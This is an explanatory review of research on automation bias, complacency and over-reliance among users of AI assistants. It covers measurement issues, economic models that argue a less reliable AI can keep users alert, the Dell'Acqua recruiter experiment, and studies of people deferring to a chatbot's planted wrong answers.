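# Do imperfect AI assistants keep their users thinking? Over-reliance, complacency and the design of brainstorming tools

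## What automation bias and complacency are, and how they are measured

In psychology, automation bias and automation complacency are two ways in which people who use a mostly reliable machine come to miss its errors. Researchers first studied them in cockpits and control rooms, and now study them in people who use AI assistants (chatbots that run on large language models) to look things up, write and think of ideas.

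Suppose a user preparing a talk asks an assistant for ten facts about the history of bridges. Nine are correct, but the tenth gives the wrong year for a famous collapse, in the same fluent prose as the rest. She may look it up, notice that it clashes with something she already knows, or paste the whole list into her slides. If she had asked for ten ideas for the talk instead, perhaps none would be plainly false, but one might rest on a mistaken premise, and catching it would take much the same attention.

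### The terms and their neighbours

*Automation bias* means giving a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants, often in place of one's own search for information. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A user who pastes an assistant's list into an important talk without reading it is complacent. If she looks up a year from the list, finds a different one in a good encyclopedia and keeps the assistant's version because it sounds authoritative, she has checked but is still biased.

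Psychologists sort the resulting mistakes by what the machine did. A *commission error* is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when the user puts the assistant's wrong year on her slide. An *omission error* is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. For example, the user might leave in a false figure she typed herself because the assistant missed it when proofreading her slides.

Complacency differs from the vigilance decrement, which is the decline in people's ability to spot rare signals the longer they keep watch. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe complacency as a shift of attention away from the automated task and towards the person's other tasks. This can happen even when the person isn't tired. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*,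 recall the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet who focused on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged. The plane slowly lost altitude and crashed in clear weather.

Whether that crew was complacent depends on how often they should have looked. Some researchers infer complacency only from a missed failure, but Merritt and colleagues object that this comes close to defining complacency by its result. The alternative is to compare a person's rate of checking with the optimal rate. This definition is better but harder to apply, because someone must first work out what the optimal rate is.

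*Over-reliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting AI output that is right. *Appropriate reliance* is accepting output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This definition is common but not settled, and *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature does not define the term well. All three terms describe what a user did with an output, not why. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that over-reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is a state of mind, and that people with little trust in a tool may still rely on it to save time. The definitions also depend on whether the output was right, not on how carefully the user checked it. A user who accepts a false claim after checking it against two reputable books that make the same mistake has over-relied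 without being complacent, and one who pastes in a true claim unread has relied appropriately by luck.

*Cognitive offloading* is using an outside aid to reduce the mental work a task demands, such as writing a shopping list or asking an assistant for ten ideas before trying to think of any. It does not imply a mistake. *Deskilling* is a lasting loss of unaided ability after a period of relying on a tool, so it shows only when the tool is gone. Ibrahim and colleagues use *overdependence* for something between the two, a habit of letting the system replace one's own judgement. Unlike over-reliance, which happens one output at a time, overdependence can develop even if the assistant has never misled the user.

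### Where the concepts came from

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that engineers install automatic controllers in industrial plants because the controllers do the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure they are working. Nobody can keep effective watch for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators also lose manual skill and working knowledge without practice, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest. Where the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Requiring operators to keep a log was a classic way to hold their attention, but people could copy down readings without taking them in.

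Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished the use of automation from its misuse, or over-reliance, and its disuse, or neglect, which they attributed largely to false alarms. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people who do the remaining work. Later experimenters narrowed misuse and disuse to events they could count. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) define misuse as accepting incorrect advice and disuse as rejecting correct advice.

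*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported the experiment that established automation bias in the literature. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students worked through a simulated flight on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the map and gauges were always right.

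Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who never had it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though gauges in plain view contradicted them. These figures don't distinguish complacency from bias, since a student may not have looked at the gauge or may have seen it and trusted the aid instead. Skitka ran further studies to separate the two.

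The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still made mistakes by following it, although those who thought it failed more often made fewer.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The 1999 abstract reports that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it, which is true for the events the aid got wrong. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68 for those without it. A worked example shows how both results can be true.

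Suppose an assistant produces 100 outputs, 90 right and 10 wrong, and Ana accepts 92 of them while Ben accepts 85. These totals are a poor measure of how well either user judges the outputs. Ana's 92 could include all 90 right outputs and only 2 wrong ones, which would make her an excellent judge, or 82 right outputs and all 10 wrong ones. Suppose she actually accepts 86 right outputs and 6 wrong ones, while Ben accepts 83 right and 2 wrong. A decision counts as correct if the user accepts a right output or rejects a wrong one.

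| User | Right outputs accepted (of 90) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 86 | 6 | 90 | 60% | 4.4% |
| Ben | 83 | 2 | 91 | 20% | 7.8% |
| Someone who accepts everything | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100% | 0% |

On accuracy Ana and Ben are a point apart, and Ana ties with a person who reads nothing. Yet she let through three times as many errors as Ben did. To see that, one needs two rates. The over-reliance rate is the number of wrong outputs accepted divided by all the wrong outputs. The under-reliance rate is the number of right outputs rejected divided by all the right ones. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *O* the over-reliance rate and *U* the under-reliance rate, then

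accuracy = 1 − (*e* × *O* + (1 − *e*) × *U*).

When *e* is 0.1, under-reliance counts nine times as much as over-reliance in the total. This imbalance grows as the tool becomes more accurate. If one output in a hundred is wrong, a user who accepts everything scores 99%.

Measuring the two rates separately also makes it possible to weight each kind of mistake by its harm. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a needless rejection, Ana's mistakes total 64 points (six missed errors at ten points each, plus four needless rejections at one point each) and Ben's total 27. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the totals are nearly equal, at 10 and 9.

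Real studies show the same masking. In one experiment, students with an aid that was right 88% of the time scored 88.67, which puts them, as a group, roughly where Ana is. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether explanations help people use AI advice. Adding them raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system laid out its advice, but this gain does not mean that people became better at catching errors. When the advice was wrong, participants corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

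*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics. Sixteen reported accuracy, thirteen reported an over-reliance rate, and only eight reported an under-reliance rate.

Even the two rates cannot show whether a user followed the assistant or already agreed with it. One of the two wrong outputs Ben accepted may have matched a mistake he already believed, in which case the assistant did not mislead him. Most experimenters therefore have people answer first, then show them the advice and let them revise. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two ratios for this procedure. Relative AI reliance is how often users switched to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often users kept their own answer when they began right and the AI was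 wrong. Gegoff and colleagues guarded against lucky agreement by giving credit for accepting a correct recommendation only if the participant could also say whether the information behind it was accurate.

These measures assume that users can accept or reject an output and that the output is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that conversation with a chatbot meets neither condition, because influence builds up over many turns, an answer can be partly right, and many questions have no agreed correct answer. They suggest measuring how much of the assistant's text remains in the user's final draft and whether the user reached the goal. For a list of ideas, the first measure shows how much the user relied on the assistant, but not whether that reliance was wise. Acceptance rates also leave out omission errors, because when the assistant fails to give a warning, there is no output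 to accept or reject.

### Three ways to measure critical thinking

*Critical thinking* is the deliberate analysis and evaluation of claims before accepting them. It overlaps with checking, but a person can perform a check without thinking, as Bainbridge's log-keepers did. Studies of AI use measure critical thinking with self-reports, reasoning tests or counts of errors caught, and findings sometimes seem contradictory because the studies used different measures.

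Self-reports are easy to collect, and they capture what observers can't see, such as how much effort someone felt they made over a month of office work. They can also correlate with measured performance. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) describes a 13-item questionnaire, developed across six studies with 1,341 people, about whether people verify AI output, understand how models fail and reflect on the consequences of relying on them. Higher scorers were better at telling true from false in a fact-checking task with a chatbot.

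What people report is only loosely related to what they do, though. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. Some validation studies compare self-reports only with other self-reports. Merritt and colleagues, for example, tested their scale of attitudes to monitoring against how often respondents said they would monitor a machine in imagined situations. More fundamentally, people cannot report errors they failed to notice.

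A reasoning test sets problems with known answers, such as short arguments with a hidden flaw, and usually takes the assistant away to measure what a person can do alone. It can detect deskilling if people take it before and after some months with a tool, and a comparison group takes it without using the tool. A single sitting cannot detect deskilling, because heavy AI users may score lower either because AI use weakened their reasoning or because weaker reasoners use AI more. The test also does not measure whether people use their reasoning ability when the assistant is available. Someone who can find a flaw during a test may not look for it when a finished answer is already on the screen.

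Counting the errors users catch comes closest to measuring what matters in the case of the ten facts. The experimenter often uses a *planted error*, a mistake deliberately put into the tool's output, and records who finds it. This measures behaviour while people use the tool, but the result depends on knowledge as well as thought. A historian of engineering will spot the wrong year immediately, while a novice may think carefully about the list and still miss it. False alarms must also be counted, since a user who rejects everything catches every error. The method also needs errors that everyone can agree on, so it suits lists of facts much better than lists of ideas.

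### Three views of the imperfect assistant

Some argue that a visibly imperfect assistant keeps its users alert. On this view, people who occasionally run into mistakes come to expect them and keep checking, while users of a nearly flawless tool stop checking and miss its rare errors.

Others hold that relying on an AI tool weakens thinking no matter how often the tool errs. They argue that people defer to fluent answers even after seeing the tool fail, and gradually become less able to do the thinking they hand over to it.

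Still others hold that it is often right to check a good tool less. Attention is limited, and a user who checks in proportion to the error rate and the stakes will miss some errors without having done anything wrong.

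## The view that an imperfect tool keeps its user alert

People tend to check facts when they expect the effort to be worthwhile. Suppose the user preparing her talk on bridges needs two minutes to look up a fact. If the assistant gets one fact in four wrong, she will find an error for every eight minutes of checking. If it gets one in a hundred wrong, finding each error will take her more than three hours, and she may well stop looking.

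Those who favour an imperfect assistant argue that frequent errors keep the user checking its work. Her slides become more accurate, though, only if the extra errors she catches outnumber the extra errors the assistant makes. Economists have built models in which this happens, and an experiment with professional recruiters appears to show it happening at work.

### Why an employer might choose a less reliable AI

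Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider a manager who has both an AI and an employee look for the best of several projects. The AI finds it with probability *E*, at no extra cost. The employee finds it with probability *e*, which he can raise by working harder. If the AI has the final say, his work matters only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. A better AI therefore gives him less reason to work.

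With the simplest cost of effort that Athey and colleagues use, the employee chooses *e* = 1 − *E*. If he and the manager want the same project, she can expect this share of its value:

*E* + (1 − *E*) × (1 − *E*).

The *E* on its own covers the cases where the AI finds the project, and the product covers those where the AI fails and the employee succeeds. With no AI, the manager gets the full value, because the employee works hard enough to be sure of finding the project. She gets 75% of it with an AI that succeeds half the time, 84% with one that succeeds 80% of the time, and the full value again only with one that always succeeds.

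These numbers are extreme, since few employees can be sure of success even if they work hard. A better AI hurts the manager only if she and the employee want much the same thing and the employee's effort falls steeply as the AI improves. If the employee's favourite project is worth only half as much to the manager as her own favourite, every improvement in the AI helps her. The argument therefore applies to a worker who cares about the right result but finds the work tiring.

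The manager can also raise the employee's effort without making the AI worse, by giving him the final say. Athey and colleagues show that he works at least as hard when he has it. They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose choices the employee dislikes so much that he works to avoid them. Athey gives an example in *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Some hiring managers prefer people who resemble them. If an unbiased AI recommended other candidates, these managers would read every application closely, but they would do so to defend their bias by making a case for their favourites.

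### A user who can pay to be certain

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) models a recruiter who uses an AI to help decide whether to hire or reject a candidate, who is either good or bad. The AI gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. The recruiter can follow the score without effort, or spend effort *C* to learn for certain whether the candidate is good. A right decision is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. In the simplest case, she thinks the candidate is equally likely to be good or bad before she sees the score.

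The number *a* measures the AI's precision. A good candidate scores below any value x with probability x^a, and a bad candidate scores above 1 − x with the same probability. When *a* is 1, good and bad candidates score alike, so the AI is useless. As *a* grows, good candidates' scores move towards 1 and bad candidates' scores towards 0. The AI's error rate on its own is 0.5^a, which is how often someone would be wrong if they hired every candidate scoring above 0.5 and rejected the rest.

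From the score the recruiter works out the posterior, which is the probability that the candidate is good given that score. By Bayes' rule,

posterior = s^(a−1) ÷ (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)).

If she decides on the score alone, her chance of being wrong is the posterior if she rejects the candidate and 1 minus the posterior if she hires. Learning the truth costs her *C*, so it is worth doing only when the posterior lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. With *C* at 0.2, she investigates unless the score leaves her at least 80% sure either way.

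The score *t* at which the posterior equals *C* marks where she stops investigating:

r = (C ÷ (1−C))^(1÷(a−1)), and t = r ÷ (1+r).

She rejects everyone below *t* and hires everyone above 1 − *t* without investigating. She investigates everyone in between and makes no mistakes about them. A good candidate falls below *t* with probability t^a, and a bad one lands above 1 − *t* with the same probability, so t^a is the error rate of the recruiter and the AI as a team. For example, when *a* is 2, *r* is 0.25, *t* is 0.2 and the team is wrong 0.2² = 4% of the time.

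| Precision *a* | AI alone wrong | Candidates the user investigates | Team wrong | User's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 35.4% | 90% | 1.4% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 25% | 60% | 4.0% | 0.84 |
| 2.5 | 17.7% | 39% | 4.3% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 6% | 1.2% | 0.98 |

As the AI improves, its scores become more reliable, but the recruiter also follows more of them without checking. Team accuracy falls at first, because the loss from her checking less outweighs the gain from better scores, and rises later, when the gain is larger. It is therefore U-shaped in *a*, and for this recruiter it is lowest when the AI is right about 80% of the time.

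The result depends on the assumption that effort always yields the truth, which is why the team is perfect when the AI is useless. Dell'Acqua chose this assumption for simplicity, and notes that if effort improved accuracy without guaranteeing it, the curve would be J-shaped, and the team would do much better with the best AI than with none.

The cost of effort, *C*, matters just as much. If a team replaces an AI that is right 75% of the time with one that is right 85% of the time, its error rate rises from 1.0% to 1.6% when *C* is 0.1, barely changes when *C* is 0.2 (4.0% to 4.1%), and falls from 9.0% to 7.1% when *C* is 0.3. So we can't use the model to predict whether this improvement will lead to more errors unless we know how burdensome people find the work.

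Dell'Acqua also proves that a user who underestimates the AI makes more accurate decisions. Suppose the AI's precision is 5 but the recruiter believes it is 2. She investigates about a third of the candidates instead of 6%, and the team's error rate drops from 1.2% to 0.03%. With an AI whose precision really was 2, the error rate would be 4.0%. So in his own model, a good AI that its user underestimates leads to far fewer errors than a bad one. Dell'Acqua warns that the theorem leaves out overconfident users who overrule an AI that is more accurate than they are, and such overconfidence matters a great deal in his experiment.

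### Who bears the loss

The last column of the table gives the user's payoff, which is her rate of right decisions minus *C* for each investigation. It rises from each row to the next and can never fall as the AI improves, because she can still work as hard as before and can rely more safely on the scores she follows. Even at the bottom of the U she is better off than with a weaker AI, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the accuracy she loses. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) also finds, using a different model of unreliable AI, that the user's welfare rises with the AI's proficiency as long as her skill stays fixed.

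The case for a worse AI therefore depends on someone else being harmed when the user relaxes, most obviously an employer, who wants right decisions and does not feel the recruiter's fatigue. He could pay her to keep checking, but Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed rises sharply as errors become rarer. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each correct output, and checking an output takes effort she values at 50 cents. If one output in ten is wrong, the firm must pay at least $5 per correct output to make checking worthwhile. If one in a hundred is wrong, it must pay at least $50, and it pays this on nearly every output, including those that needed no correction. Bastani and Cachon conclude that a firm may rationally prefer a less reliable AI. They also suggest a cheaper remedy, an AI that is predictably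 strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people know where to look.

Highly accurate AI could also harm society as a whole. In the model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), people's own efforts add to a shared stock of general knowledge. If AI recommendations become accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response, that stock can shrink to nothing, even though each person still gets excellent advice. Welfare is then highest at an intermediate level of AI accuracy. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative reads this as grounds for a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy, but the result is too conditional to give such strong measures much support. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) notes that extra accuracy does harm only past a threshold, and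 only if people's effort responds strongly enough and the model's assumptions about how different kinds of knowledge complement each other hold.

Finally, the user may learn less over time, a loss she does not consider now. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, proposes that people learn to judge claims mainly from the checks they make themselves, and that they check more when they think the assistant is fallible. An assistant that is always right could then teach them less than one known to err, even if a correct explanation follows every answer. The theory also implies that the fallible assistant loses this advantage when the task itself forces people to check. So far Trattner has studied the theory only in simulations.

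### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired through an online freelance platform at their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to call for an interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a numeracy test, so he knew which decisions were right. The recruiters clicked buttons to reveal sections of each CV, and the website recorded their clicks and how long they spent.

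Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, a near-perfect one, or no AI. The near-perfect AI passed on the true answers. The other two came from algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier study, so their errors were genuine, unlike the planted errors that some designers now propose. The recruiters read a description of their AI before they started. They judged four applications without it and eight with it, learning after each whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which they got no feedback. Dell'Acqua dropped 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 5,184 decisions.

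He measured accuracy as the share of right decisions and also as a score that combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. On the second measure, a confident right answer scores high and a confident wrong one scores low. The figures below are his estimated effects added to the averages of the group without AI.

| Group | Right decisions | Confidence-weighted score | Seconds per application | Followed the AI |
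|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | – |
| 75% AI | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 53% |
| 85% AI | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 74% |
| Near-perfect AI | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 85% |

The recruiters with the 75% AI were right one percentage point more often than those with the 85% AI, but chance alone would often produce a gap that large (p = 0.52). The claim that people worked better with the worse AI rests on the confidence-weighted score, where the gap is about 0.2 points and the p-value is 0.06 or 0.05, depending on which background variables the analysis includes. Dell'Acqua registered both measures in advance, so he did not choose the weighted score after seeing the results. However, that score also rises when people become surer of decisions that were already right. His model and the argument for imperfect tools are both about how many decisions are wrong, and the experiment found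 no clear difference between the two AIs on that measure.

The time figures are much stronger evidence. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds, or roughly 50%, longer on each application than the group without AI, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. They did not click on significantly more sections of the CVs, so they seem to have spent longer on much the same information. They may have been thinking harder about the candidate, or puzzling over advice they did not trust.

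Recruiters with the 85% AI, on the other hand, took about as long as those with no AI, so the time they spent gives no sign that they put in less effort. This fits better with a visibly weak AI prompting extra effort than with a good AI reducing it.

Some retellings overstate the results. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a passage from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* saying that recruiters with the high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In the data, they did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

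### Learning, wording and caught errors

Dell'Acqua writes in his abstract that recruiters with the low-quality (75%) AI learned to work with it and improved. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a later summary from the HBS AI Institute, where he works, repeats the claim. But his own breakdown of the 32 main applications shows little sign of improvement between the first half and the second. The AI added 3.3 percentage points to accuracy in the first half and 3.1 in the second, and 0.295 and then 0.302 to the weighted score. The extra time recruiters spent fell from about 12 seconds to 8. They may have learned something during the practice rounds, but he left those out of his main analysis.

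He also reports that the benefit of the weaker AI came mainly from experienced recruiters. It raised the weighted score by 0.29 for recruiters with much experience and by 0.12 for those with little. But the less experienced group had only about 49 recruiters, and the uncertainty around their figure is more than twice the figure itself. The difference may be real, but the experiment was too small to establish it.

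A more serious problem is that the two AIs were also described differently. Recruiters with the 85% AI read that it had been performing "very well", that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates and that it had made "a few mistakes". Recruiters with the 75% AI read "well", "pleased" and "some mistakes". Collins points out that nobody can tell which difference caused the effect, and he suspects that it was not the accuracy figure. The practice rounds cannot have done much to show recruiters the difference in accuracy, because over eight applications the 75% AI would make two errors on average and the 85% AI about one.

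If the wording caused the effect, the finding still supports the idea that doubt makes people more careful. But it doesn't support making the tool worse, because a designer could describe the better AI just as modestly. Dell'Acqua's theorem about users who underestimate the AI points to the same solution.

The accuracy figures also don't show how many of the AI's errors the recruiters caught. The published averages allow a rough estimate if following the AI meant giving the same yes or no answer. In that case, recruiters with the near-perfect AI should have followed it as often as they decided correctly, and they did. By this estimate, recruiters with the 85% AI accepted about half of its wrong recommendations and rejected about a fifth of its right ones. Those with the 75% AI accepted only about 5% of its wrong recommendations but rejected 31% of its right ones.

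The much lower over-reliance and somewhat higher under-reliance are what one would expect if visible errors keep people alert, but the results are too good to trust. These recruiters would have had to spot nearly every AI error, including those on close calls, although unaided recruiters were right only 72% of the time. They also followed the AI on only 53% of applications. People who ignored it completely and were right three-quarters of the time would agree with it on about 63%, assuming their errors were unrelated to its errors. Either the recruiters rejected its advice with remarkable skill, or the figure for following does not measure simple agreement. Data on the individual decisions would be needed to settle this.

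### Would the AI have done better alone?

Collins's main objection is that the experiment compares the wrong things. The recruiters who used the AI with 85% accuracy were right only 74.4% of the time. Every team with an imperfect AI did worse than the 85% AI would have done alone. Even the recruiters with the near-perfect AI reached only 84.8%, because they kept overruling correct answers. Collins concludes that for simple prediction tasks like this one, firms should take people out of the process instead of trying to keep them attentive.

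The real recruiters' accuracy also counts against Dell'Acqua's model. In the model, a recruiter departs from the AI only when she learns the truth, so her team can never do worse than the AI alone. The real recruiters who used the 85% accurate AI scored more than ten points below it. Inattention cannot explain that shortfall, because completely inattentive recruiters would have copied every recommendation and scored 85%. The real recruiters lost accuracy by overriding the AI when it was right.

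A defender can answer that many organisations cannot remove people. The law may require a human decision, or someone may have to be accountable for the result. If a person must stay, the useful comparison is between two teams. This is a fair reply, but the argument then depends again on a one-point difference in accuracy that could easily be chance.

A better reply is that the task gave people little to contribute. The recruiters judged a test score from a few facts on a CV, the same kind of data the algorithm used. In ordinary hiring they would know things that the AI does not, and applicants might be gaming the AI. People can add a lot where their errors differ from the machine's. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people judged the sentiment of texts in two tasks and answered law-school admission questions in a third. In the sentiment tasks,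 people working with the AI were right 91.2% and 88.9% of the time, against 87.7% and 81.5% for people alone and 84.0% for the AI alone in both. In the law-school task they were right 69.3% of the time, against 58.2% for people alone and 65.0% for the AI alone, although that advantage did not generalise to new questions and people.

On all 23 items that the AI got wrong, even these successful teams did worse than people working alone. They did better overall because the AI's right answers helped them on many more items.

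Which case applies seems to depend on how good the person is compared with the AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. A recruiter who is right 72% of the time and works with an AI that is right 85% of the time falls in the second group. The alertness argument is strongest for tasks where the user still knows better than the tool, and there are fewer of these as the tool improves.

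### Later tests and rival explanations

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the recruiter experiment. The closest later studies gave people AI models of differing strength and measured how fast and how well they worked with each. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave 300 professional translators one of 13 language models or none. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, the translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, with no sign of a U-shaped pattern.

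A larger experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), tested over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, again with 13 models. Access to any model raised the average grade from 3.32 to 3.91 out of 7, and each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 8%. But the quality of people's work did not improve with newer models, even though the models' unaided output did. Merali attributes this to people stopping when the work seems good enough and taking the rest of the benefit as saved time.

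That looks like Dell'Acqua's user, who puts in less effort when the AI improves. But the quality of the work stayed level, so a weaker model would only have made these professionals work longer. Merali graded finished work and did not count the errors people caught, so users might still have missed a larger share of the models' mistakes as the models made fewer of them.

If better AI does sometimes make teams worse, the reason may be double-counted evidence rather than lost effort. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) describes how this could happen. Suppose a recruiter sees a mathematics degree on a CV and the AI recommends the candidate largely because of the same degree. If she treats the recommendation as separate evidence, she counts the degree twice. When the AI's evidence overlaps heavily with hers, a stronger AI increases the double-counting, and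 the team can get worse even though she works as hard as ever. Asking her to pay more attention would not fix this, but she might do better if she knew what the AI had already taken into account.

Misjudging the AI can do similar damage. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited time among projects. If she judges the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always raises her total output, because she uses the time she saves to complete more projects. If she overrates it, she puts in too little effort, and a better AI can lower her output. If she underrates it, she still gains from improvements, but more slowly. Dell'Acqua's user could not gain by reallocating her time, since she had nothing else to do with the time she saved.

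The best-supported claim is that people make less effort when an AI seems reliable. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident, though they also gave its predictions too little weight. No one has tested whether the extra vigilance prompted by a less accurate AI outweighs the loss of accuracy. An experimenter would have to combine each level of accuracy with each description of the AI, on a task where people know something the AI does not, and count both the correct advice they reject and the errors they catch.

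## The view that people defer to AI even when it errs

An assistant's errors can keep a user alert only if she notices them. If she misses the wrong year in the list of bridge facts, she has no reason to trust the next list less, even if she knows chatbots make mistakes.

Those who think an AI's imperfection offers little protection against over-reliance cite experiments in which people often accepted an AI's wrong answers even though they were free to reject them.

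### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny instead of working one out. They use *cognitive offloading* only when the person keeps thinking about the result.

Their participants solved seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has an obvious answer that is wrong and a correct answer that takes some thought. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. A chat window running ChatGPT appeared beside each puzzle, and participants could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

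Of the 359 participants in the first experiment, 121 had no chatbot. The rest opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time (an under-reliance rate of 7.3%) and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time (the over-reliance rate).

People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, including puzzles on which they never opened it. Their confidence averaged 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without it. Those who happened to get more puzzles with wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident. People who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed it less often.

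The 79.8% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because the planted errors were the answers people tend to give anyway, and people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy, about 14 points across all puzzles, is a better measure. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't open it, this comes to about 27 extra wrong answers for every 100 puzzles on which people consulted a faulty chatbot. In most of the other cases where they followed it, they would probably have been wrong on their own.

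The experiment also can't show how much anyone thought. Shaw and Nave count every adopted wrong answer as surrender, but a person might have worked on the puzzle, reached the obvious but wrong answer, and then found that the chatbot agreed.

In another online experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid one group 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% in the group without these incentives and feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of advice in general.

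But the people given incentives and feedback had also become much better at the puzzles. Without the chatbot, they solved 64.2% of them, against 42.4% for the other group. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, the figures were 45.5% and 30.7%. In both groups, wrong advice led people to miss a little over a quarter of the puzzles they would have got right on their own. Incentives and feedback improved people's reasoning but did not reduce this share. Shaw and Nave gave the two together, so we can't tell from their data which one helped.

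### Fewer people say "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

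In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. Across the groups with no money at stake, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some people must therefore have missed questions they would otherwise have got right, as well as wrongly answering ones they would have skipped. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised it from 30 to 76 out of 100.

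Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this before every question. Among people with the AI, the share of questions declined rose from 2% to 8%. They consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. But people facing the same stakes without the AI declined 41% of the questions. The pattern was much the same when the AI's answer appeared automatically.

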